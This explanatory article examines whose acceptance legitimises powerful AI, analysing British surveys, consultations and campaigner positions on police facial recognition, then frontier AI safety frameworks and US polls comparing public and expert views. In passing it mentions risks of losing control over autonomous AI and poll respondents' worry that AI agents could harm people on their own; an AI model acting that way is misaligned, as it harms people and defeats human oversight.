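# Whose acceptance counts when powerful AI is deployed: public opinion, advocates, experts and consent

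## What makes a powerful AI deployment legitimate, and why does acceptance matter?

Police forces and governments often defend powerful artificial intelligence (AI) by saying that the public accepts it, and campaigners often reply that nobody agreed to it. Both sides assume that acceptance is relevant to legitimacy, meaning a body's right to make decisions that bind or affect other people. The dispute particularly concerns intrusive AI, which watches, identifies or profiles people who have not individually agreed to it, and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

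Live facial recognition is the clearest example of the first. According to the Metropolitan Police, cameras on a van parked in a busy London street capture an image of each person who walks through the area, and the system compares it with a watchlist. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office says that the system deletes the image immediately if there is no match, and that an officer decides whether to approach the person if there may be one. More than three million faces passed the force's cameras in a single year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, and nearly all of them belonged to people the police were not looking for.

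Passers-by have not individually consented to police facial recognition, and Parliament has not passed a law specifically about it. The Home Office traces its legal basis to common law powers and a "patchwork" of equalities, human rights and data protection law. It says that a resident of Croydon, in south London, would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own paperwork to understand why the cameras are on the high street. A court has found the London force's policy compatible with human rights law. The government now plans a statute and a watchdog, but it had already paid to triple the number of vans, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

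The head of the force, Sir Mark Rowley, also said after the court ruling that "the public is firmly on our side," and called the campaign groups that want the cameras stopped out of step with public opinion. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, objects that police scan people's faces "without their consent." It was writing about a handheld version that 100 London officers were trying out in November 2026. Both claims can be true, because Rowley was talking about the population as a whole and the campaigners were talking about each person scanned.

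When a company releases a frontier model, its customers have at least agreed to some terms of service. But the gravest harms that safety researchers discuss, such as AI-enabled biological weapons or the loss of control over autonomous systems, could also fall on people who have never used the product. The company makes the first decision about that risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to get developers to apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the policy relied on a word like "severe" without defining it in measurable terms. It was also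 unclear who had the final say. The study scored only documents, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests.

Governments have begun to review AI models before release, on varying terms. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described an American scheme that gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. OpenAI said it would take part, Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was describing a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models. The US administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute but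 has since reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute cannot block a release, Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, whereas the European Union's AI Act, which an elected parliament passed, includes a power to withdraw systems that break its rules. A farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot has had no part in any of these arrangements, even through a representative.

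### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy in the sense used so far is a moral claim, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is rightful. A survey can measure that belief without settling the moral claim, though a long tradition in social science comes close to treating the two as the same.

That tradition goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises it, a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. This definition lets researchers explain obedience without taking sides. But the political theorist David Beetham pointed out that if legitimacy is only a matter of belief, a government can make itself legitimate with a good enough publicity campaign. It would also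 follow that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people can justify it by the beliefs they hold, rather than when they believe it is legitimate.

Beetham set out three conditions, each of which adds to legitimacy. First, the powerful must have acquired their power, and must use it, according to established rules. Second, beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates must justify those rules, which includes showing that the arrangement serves a general interest and not only that of the powerful. Third, the subordinates must have expressed consent through an action their society recognises as consent, such as voting or entering into a contract. Power can fall short on the second condition before anyone complains. Beetham's example was the British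 electoral system, whose results had drifted away from the votes cast while people still believed in fair representation.

Rowley defended face scanning by saying that it was lawful, that the public supported it and that it worked. Lawfulness meets Beetham's first condition, and effectiveness against crime goes some way towards meeting the second. Public support doesn't meet the third, because telling a pollster that you approve of the cameras doesn't commit you to anything or authorise anyone. Beetham thought that asking people whether they believe a power is legitimate meant "looking in the wrong place"; he wanted public evidence, found in laws and acts. On his scheme, polls are useful for finding out what beliefs the police and the policed really share.

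Beetham, however, was writing as a social scientist, and he measured power against a society's own beliefs, whatever they were. The philosopher John Rawls supplies a moral standard. Rawls held that the state's coercive power must be justified, and Rost, who borrows the idea for AI, tests whether all reasonable people could accept the reasons given. Because the test is what people could accept rather than what they do accept, an unpopular measure may pass and a popular one may fail, for instance if its defenders can tell the people it burdens only that they were outvoted. The test also requires less than full justice, since someone may think a decision wrong and still grant that the body had the right to make it.

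The argument for holding an AI company to a standard of legitimacy made for states rests on the scale of its decisions, even though releasing a model coerces no one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that legitimacy is a problem when a private actor makes decisions that could affect humanity as a whole, and suggests that the changes advanced AI brings may be profound enough to need democratic consent. Rost rated six ways of governing AI and marked the leading developers' voluntary commitments "failing" on legitimacy, because the developers write the commitments, choose which risks they cover and judge their own compliance. Rost rated the EU's AI Act "strained" despite its far stronger democratic backing, partly because private standards bodies fill in so much of what it requires. Rost says that another analyst could reasonably differ on the borderline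 ratings.

### Acceptance, acceptability, support and consent

People use these four words almost interchangeably. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the British government's plans and said a consultation had been necessary to make sure facial recognition "was acceptable to the wider public". In everyday English, that means the public accepts it. Counting how many people accept it cannot settle whether it deserves to be accepted.

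Acceptance means that people approve of something or tolerate it, for whatever reason. Support is a stronger form of acceptance, in which people want the thing to go ahead. Acceptability is a judgement about whether the thing merits acceptance, given good reasons and information. Consent is a person's informed, voluntary and specific permission, and it changes what others may do to that person.

The police van example shows how acceptance, support, consent and acceptability can differ. Suppose shoppers dislike the cameras but walk past anyway, because the street is the only way to the station and they see no point in complaining. They accept the van but neither support it nor consent to being scanned. In the next town, after a stabbing, residents demand a van because they think it detects knives. They support it, and so accept it, but because of a false belief, and nobody who walks past next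 week has consented. Elsewhere, the police propose a brief, closely supervised search for a missing child, and residents reject it because of a false rumour that the force sells the pictures. That use may well be acceptable even though nobody accepts it. A campaigner who wants every van scrapped might still volunteer to walk past one so that engineers can measure its errors. She consents to the scan without accepting the scheme, and she may be right to oppose it.

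Some people have no attitude towards a deployment because they don't know it is happening. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a trial at London stations, and Big Brother Watch suggested in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that travellers were caught up in it "likely without even realising". The Metropolitan Police say that signs make their own deployments highly visible. How many people read the signs is an empirical question, and it matters because someone who hasn't noticed a camera can hardly be said to put up with it.

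### Why acceptance might matter, and whose

One reason acceptance matters is that people have authority over their own lives. John Locke made the classic political case for this in the seventeenth century, arguing that individuals begin free and equal and that nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent". Even Locke did not think consent was enough, since he held that a government that violates natural law is illegitimate whoever agreed to it. On this view, the acceptance that counts is that of the people a decision acts on. For the van, that means everyone who walks past, including tourists and children, whom a poll of adult Londoners would miss. Some of these people also run a higher risk than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that in one set of ten false alerts from the London cameras, eight involved people from black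 ethnic backgrounds. The police fairly replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but approval from people who are seldom misidentified still could not replace approval from those who are. With a frontier model, the group may include most of humanity, and it is hard to say how far it extends.

Acceptance may also be evidence that a policy is a good one. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Acceptance doesn't create that justification, but it can be a sign of it, just as a patient's willingness to go back to a doctor can be a sign that the doctor is good. This evidence is only as good as the knowledge of the people who accept the policy. Acceptance therefore counts for more when it comes from people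 who are well placed to judge, such as engineers who know the error rates, detectives, someone the system once wrongly flagged, or ordinary citizens who have had time to study the matter. This is also a reason to hear from advocacy groups, which are unelected but may know the details of the policy.

Acceptance also matters because it helps secure compliance. Weber thought that faith in a social order made it more stable than self-interest or habit could, and ministers reason similarly when they say that wider use of facial recognition depends on "maintaining public confidence over the long term". On this view, the people who count are those whose cooperation the deployer needs. Beetham observed that the powerful everywhere have to "bind in" at least their most significant subordinates, who may be few. A police force needs witnesses, jurors and a Parliament willing to fund it, while an AI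 company needs customers, staff, investors and governments. Neither needs much from the people who bear the risk, because a camera can scan people's faces without their approval, and people who don't deal with an AI company have no business to withdraw from it.

The broad support among Londoners that Rowley appeals to is good evidence that the force can keep using its vans without losing public cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the policy is sound, unless the respondents knew how the system works, and it cannot replace an individual passer-by's permission.

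### The instruments

Officials and researchers often use more than one method to find out what people accept. For its planned facial recognition law, the British government drew on a survey of 3,920 adults, a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and a separate dialogue with under-represented groups, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

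A probability survey draws its respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. An opt-in survey questions people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, and the pollster then weights the answers so that the group resembles the population. Either kind of survey can be called "nationally representative". An open consultation accepts views from anyone, so the respondents select themselves. It is useful for collecting arguments but a poor way to learn how common they are. The Home Office nevertheless cited its consultation as showing "strong support" for police use of the technology.

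Two other methods give people time to learn about an issue before giving their views. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings and a chance to discuss the issue, and then survey them again. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen by lottery to resemble the population meets over several days and agrees on recommendations.

An election reaches the whole electorate and binds the losers, but a single vote has to cover every issue, including AI, taxes and hospitals. Of all these instruments, elections fit Beetham's third condition most directly, because voting itself confers legitimacy, whatever the voter's motives.

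## How far apart are the public and civil liberties groups on intrusive AI such as police facial recognition?

British police use facial recognition in three ways, and public support differs between them. According to POST, the British Parliament's science office, all three use software that turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and scores how similar it is to other templates in a database. The software disregards any score below a threshold, which for some live police systems is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more people by mistake.

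Police use retrospective facial recognition after a crime to identify an unknown suspect from a picture, perhaps from CCTV or social media. An officer searches for the face in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and the software lists the closest matches for a person to check. Forces in England and Wales used it about 253,000 times in 2024. Live facial recognition, the kind used in police vans, compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using it. In officer-initiated recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone they have stopped and find out who they are, usually because the person can't or won't say. This handheld version is on trial in London.

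### What the Home Office survey found

The best evidence on what people in England and Wales think of all three comes from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The survey invited a random sample of 9,676 people from a panel that recruits members by address rather than letting them sign up, and 3,920 answered online in January 2025. It included extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, where the police are leading users of the technology, and weighted the answers to match the population. The result is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,706 people, so chance is unlikely to have moved the main figures by more than two percentage points, though the 60% who didn't reply may think differently from those who did.

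Overall, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, while the remaining quarter took neither side. Most of the support was mild, as 14% supported it strongly and 49% said they tended to support it.

The researchers then described particular uses and asked how acceptable each one was. The table leaves out people who were unsure.

| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
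|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, to identify a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Live, to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Live, in a high-crime area | 45% | 34% | 15% | 3% |
| Live, in a low-crime area | 14% | 22% | 45% | 15% |
| Officer-initiated | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

Public acceptance of using live recognition to find suspects ranges from 24% to 88%, depending on which answers are counted. Only 24% of people accept it without reservation, which is the figure a campaigner could report, and 59% find it always or usually acceptable. The Home Office's own summary used 88%, which includes everyone who said "sometimes". That answer could have come from someone who would allow a facial recognition van only to look for a terrorist at an airport, or from someone slightly worried about vans on the high street. Counting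 both as acceptance is reasonable if the question is whether the police should have the technology at all, but it is a poor argument for routine use.

Absolute opposition is rarer than the table suggests. The researchers showed a list of offences to the 306 people who had said that using live recognition to find suspects was never acceptable. More than half of them then accepted it for murder (54%) and terrorism (52%). Only 30% still rejected it for every offence, which is between 2% and 3% of the whole sample.

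Acceptance depended heavily on location. Live facial recognition was always or usually acceptable to 79% of respondents when used in high-crime areas, against 36% in low-crime areas. When respondents picked acceptable locations from a list, 81% chose airports, 70% train and bus stations, 61% shopping centres and high streets, 38% schools, and 37% residential streets.

Views also differed by ethnicity. White respondents were more likely than others to support police use, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say that live recognition of suspects was never acceptable. The Home Office cautions that something other than ethnicity may explain these differences, and trust in the police is an obvious possible explanation. Support fell from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all, with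 72% and 46% at the levels of trust in between. Even among those with no trust in the police, fewer than half (39%) were opposed.

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, found in London that trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy predicted support for the technology. These surveys therefore partly measure people's opinion of the police. But people can support police use of the technology without trusting the police with it. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people, which Policing Insight reported, almost 80% were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police with it.

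Only 25% of the Home Office's respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and 11% had never heard of it. Many were therefore judging a description they had just read. The description of live recognition covered a van, a watchlist and an officer who reviews each possible match, but not how many faces the cameras scan, how often the system is wrong, or that no specific law governs its use.

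It is hard to say whether knowing more would have made people more or less supportive. Black respondents and graduates were more likely than others to have heard about police use and to oppose it. People aged 55 and over had also heard more about it, but were more likely to support it.

### Surveys with other sponsors

The Home Office wants to expand facial recognition and helped write the questionnaire for its own survey, so its results need checking against surveys with other sponsors. The civil liberties group Liberty was a partner in King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of more than 2,000 adults in June 2025. The researchers asked how comfortable people were with retrospective and live use, who should be on watchlists, and what might change their minds. They found that many people did not know how little regulation there was. POST describes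 the results on support for police use as similar to the Home Office's. This is reassuring because Liberty had no incentive to find strong public support.

*Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a February 2026 online poll of 970 adults in England and Wales by Ipsos with the Daily Mail, found that 64% supported a government plan to pay for 40 more live facial recognition vans, while 17% opposed it. Ipsos described the vans as a way to find wanted criminals in town centres and high-crime areas, without mentioning any drawbacks. When asked to weigh this benefit against privacy, 53% said they would accept a loss of privacy in public places if it helped the police catch more criminals, while 24% put ordinary citizens' privacy first, even if that made the police's job harder.

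Scotland looks like an exception, but the evidence is weak. In the Scottish Police Authority's *Live Facial Recognition Report* (2025), 49% of respondents were comfortable with Police Scotland using live recognition and 48% were uncomfortable. The survey was part of a public "national conversation", and its 2,694 respondents selected themselves. People with strong feelings are more likely to take part, so Scots in general may not be evenly split. Even among these respondents, about 60% were comfortable with each of the three particular uses the survey described.

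Face Int, a biometric security firm, paid the pollster Opinium to survey 2,000 British adults about facial recognition, and the resulting headlines differed sharply. Tarre (2026), in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition*, reported that 73% backed its use by the police and security forces. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* led with the 61% who worried about errors. Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition* focused on the 69% who thought the public should have a say in how organisations use it. A company that sells the technology has an obvious interest in the first result. It is less clear why it would publicise the second, unless to help more careful suppliers sell their products.

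Two YouGov surveys from 2019 seem to contradict each other. One, for the RSA, a charity that promotes public debate, covered more than 2,000 adults, according to Global News. Almost two in three disagreed with the police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) reported the other, a survey of 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI. The Home Office cites it as showing that around 70% supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations.

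The two YouGov surveys probably got different results partly because their questions differed. The RSA was studying decisions by computers and asked about AI in general, with facial recognition as an example, while the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about facial recognition in particular settings. Neither survey put both questions to comparable groups, so this explanation is a guess.

The Ada Lovelace survey also looks much less favourable beyond the 70% figure. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reported that only 49% supported the technology in day-to-day policing, even assuming appropriate safeguards. Identity Week's *UK group calls for halt to face recognition projects* reported that 55% wanted the government to restrict police use and 29% were uncomfortable with the police using it in any circumstances. The Home Office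 and the institute both quoted the survey accurately.

### What civil liberties groups want

The campaign groups disagree among themselves about how far restrictions should go. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) calls for a halt to the rollout until safeguards are in place. Liberty's journalists had found hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on police watchlists, and police forces lobbying to use systems they knew were racially biased.

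Big Brother Watch also wants a law. Its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) welcomed the consultation and called it especially urgent, given the government's plans for more deployments. But the group's director, Silkie Carlo, argued in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* that a government that took its consultation seriously would have stopped police use until the consultation ended.

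Other groups want more than a pause. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for broad bans on live recognition by public bodies and companies. If Parliament allows exceptions, Statewatch wants them only for law enforcement, with an independent body that can refuse any request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants governments to stop using face recognition altogether. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, focused instead on what the new law should cover. It wants rules for any tool that identifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, whether used by a police force, a local council or the tax authority, because a law limited to faces could soon be out of date.

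The reasons given by the public and civil liberties groups overlap more than their demands do. Privacy International (2026) argues that people who know they are under surveillance may change their behaviour, avoid certain groups or stay away from a protest, which would damage freedom of expression and assembly even if the cameras never made a mistake. It also objects that police systems have been more likely to flag Black and Asian people wrongly. Finally, it argues that any interference with private life needs a legitimate aim and a proper legal justification, however accurate the technology is.

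In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), writing as a law lecturer at Brunel University of London rather than for a campaign group, asked for rules that are proportionate, based on evidence and suited to the context. Under this proposal, an act of Parliament would set out general rules, oversight and the main safeguards, and secondary legislation would add the detail.

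Campaigners have fought over the limits of a useful police tool before. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. DNA matching has been very useful to the police, but in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* that Britain had violated privacy rights by indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles of people without convictions. Liberty and Privacy International, which had both made submissions in the case, were right about this limit, and the police continued to use DNA matching.

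### The consultation and the planned law

Respondents to the government's consultation could answer any number of its 17 questions. Liberty "very strongly" urged people with a view on facial recognition to take part. The Home Office received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion. It had planned from the start to approach under-represented groups, some of whom might not answer a traditional consultation.

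The consultation and the survey largely measured different things. The survey covered whether people supported police use and when they would accept it, while the consultation sought views on which technologies and users a law should cover, when use should be allowed and what safeguards the law should contain. Someone who wanted a ban and someone who wanted police to use facial recognition everywhere could both reply that a law was necessary. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response of 4 November, accordingly reports public support for a specific law but "differing views" about what should be in it.

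The government's press release said the consultation showed "strong support", but the government's own survey was a better source for that claim. The government's response uses the survey only as context for understanding where people are supportive and where they are worried. According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said more broadly that citizens "by and large" support live facial recognition but want more assurance about safety and privacy, which is a fair summary of the survey. She added that she wouldn't expect the police to use it to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, and survey respondents also preferred its use for serious crimes.

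The planned law gives the campaigners some of what they asked for. It will require independent testing for bias, and the police will have to show that a deployment is proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. It will cover other public bodies as well as the police, as JUSTICE wanted. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction, in extreme cases, against a force that breaks the rules. This falls short of Statewatch's proposal, which would make the police ask permission first. The government also did not agree to pause its use of the technology until the law is in force, and had already put £11 million into more vans, according to the Home Office.

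William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, agreed with parts of both sides. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he said live recognition was intrusive and conflicted directly with fundamental rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly. He still welcomed the plan, because a clear law could limit the harm while letting the police make the best lawful use of the technology. He had seen forces deploy it in different ways and hoped national standards would make them more consistent.

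Webster complained that the government had not explained how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, what audit powers the watchdog would have or whether it would have enough money. He also asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. A finding that 88% of people accept live recognition at least sometimes is of very little help in making that decision.

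### Facts, values and conditions

The public and the campaigners disagree partly about facts, particularly how often the technology makes mistakes. When the Home Office's respondents chose their concerns from a list, 49% picked false identification, but only 20% picked bias and 19% unreliability. London's record with live recognition is closer to the public's view than to the campaigners' warnings. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The ten errors came from millions of scans.

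Retrospective recognition has a worse record than live recognition, but the public likes it best. Tests in 2025 found that a common retrospective system wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones, and the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In November, police inspectors reported that some investigators had not known that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Home Office says it has tested a more accurate, unbiased replacement that forces can start using in 2027. The Home Office's survey of the public came before all of this. People who learned these facts might well become less keen on retrospective searches and more relaxed about live recognition vans, a change that would suit neither the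 government nor the campaigners.

The benefits are uncertain too. Fixed live recognition cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot, and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they deter anyone, because the comparison doesn't separate the cameras' effect from other changes over the year.

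Home Office data gives some support to Privacy International's claim that cameras change behaviour. If the police were using live recognition in an area, 17% of respondents said they would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, and another 4% said they would stay away completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say so. These are only intentions, and many of these people probably wouldn't act on them. But 64% of respondents thought live recognition was acceptable at protests, even though that is where Privacy International most fears the effect. Most of the public either doesn't expect this harm or doesn't think it outweighs the benefit.

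The Face Int poll suggests that many people disagree with the campaigners because their values differ. In that poll, 73% supported police use of facial recognition and 57% saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance society, so at least 30% must have held both views. These people accept a central part of the campaigners' argument but still support police use, and better information about error rates would not remove that disagreement. On the campaigners' side, Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* concedes that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves, while broader concerns about autonomy and democratic life will remain.

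A sizeable minority of the public, however, shares the campaigners' values. Almost a quarter of people in the Ipsos poll put privacy ahead of catching criminals. In a 2025 survey by the data protection regulator, the ICO, the strongest predictors of discomfort with facial recognition were worries about civil liberties, privacy and the police relying on it too much. The wider public also cares about privacy. In Liberty's July 2026 poll, more than six in ten people were concerned that the government might track where and when they used a digital identity card. Many people seem to care about privacy but make an exception for catching criminals.

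The two sides are closest on conditions. More than four in ten people in the same poll said the police should use facial recognition only once laws regulate it, and 53% in the Face Int poll would limit it to cases with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Liberty went too far in saying that the public "also wants" a halt until there are safeguards, since four in ten is not a majority and Liberty itself described the public as divided. But four in ten is several times the 11% who opposed police use in the Home Office survey. Unless opinion changed drastically in eighteen months, many of those who want laws first do not oppose the technology.

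The current disagreement is therefore largely about what the police should do until the law is in place. Live facial recognition is expanding in England and Wales while the government writes the law. The Scottish government intends to ensure that police use is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). This would satisfy Liberty's demand for safeguards first, but not Statewatch's demand for a broad prohibition. A large minority of the public in the rest of Britain appears to prefer the Scottish approach. However, the police must do without the technology while they wait, and some of the people it would have caught will remain free.

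### Employers, shops and schools

The public is much less accepting of facial recognition when the police are not involved. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 76% of people were uncomfortable with human resources departments using it in recruitment, and 77% with shops using it to track customers. Two thirds opposed its use in schools.

A later survey by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also found that people supported police use of biometrics but were sceptical about use by private organisations, as Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated* reported. They also favoured a ban on systems that track whether employees or students are paying attention, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public wary of private companies using facial recognition data to tackle crime* (2024). An employer who monitors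 workers' faces for boredom uses technology similar to that of police looking for a murderer, and may well scan far fewer people. But the benefit goes mainly to the employer, and workers can hardly refuse. Most of the public appears to want the kind of ban on this use that campaigners have failed to win on police use.

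## How far apart are the public and experts on frontier AI?

The public is more accepting of police facial recognition than civil liberties groups are, but more cautious about frontier AI than most surveyed experts. Much of the evidence comes from the United States.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

In late September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, polled a probability sample of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

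Opinion had barely moved since February, when the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. Almost nobody was undecided in the AP-NORC results, so some people who would have told Pew they were unsure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right.

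Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many people expect to die because of AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm autonomously.

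The same poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. That result is more informative than the finding that 91% thought it was important for the country to have AI guardrails, because the question about standards mentioned a downside. Quinnipiac also offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. The most popular, with 47%, was to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances.

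In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is moving too fast. The parties are slightly further apart on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Neither party has gained much from the issue so far. When asked which would handle AI better, 39% of AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted neither.

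These polls were about "AI", which covers far more than frontier models. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% of people named chatbots and only 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking about rogue superintelligence, fake videos or customer service. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then mentioned the film *Terminator*.

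The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) dealt directly with more powerful systems. It reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, whom a polling firm contacted by text message and through an online panel in autumn 2025. The survey found support for slow, regulated development and for a pause. It also found that Americans' knowledge of AI was broad but not deep. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and wanted to find support for them, so the survey would be weak evidence on its own. But Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which weren't campaigning for anything, found similar attitudes a year later.

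### What Pew found when it asked both groups

The main comparison between the public and experts is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year, and asked both groups many of the same questions.

| View | Experts | Public |
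|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |
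| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Pew found experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then contacting those living in the United States. Anyone who confirmed that their work or research related to AI could take part. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample included people who had never trained a large model. Because nobody knows exactly who makes up the population of AI experts, Pew couldn't weight the answers to match it, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

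The overall expert figure depends on who was sampled, because male and female experts gave very different answers. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public. Female experts were therefore closer to men in the general public than to male experts. The percentages also imply that only about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall expert figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

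Experts' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. People in the industry may know more about their employers' precautions, but they also have more reason to view their employers favorably. The two groups had similar confidence in the government.

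On some questions, experts were as pessimistic as the public or more so. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). About two thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each about biased decisions. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

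The public and experts were closest on regulation. Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect good results from AI, but most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much. More than half of each group also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. An AI company would therefore be wrong to cite the experts' optimism as evidence that they opposed regulation.

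Pew did this research more than two years ago, and AI has become far more capable since then. Experts have had at least as much reason as anyone to change their minds, so the 56% may be out of date.

### Do experts care less about risk, or see less of it?

Experts could be more positive about AI because they expect different things to happen, or because they mind the dangers less. A German study allows a rough test of these two explanations. Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026) reports that the study was published in *AI & Society* and used data from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

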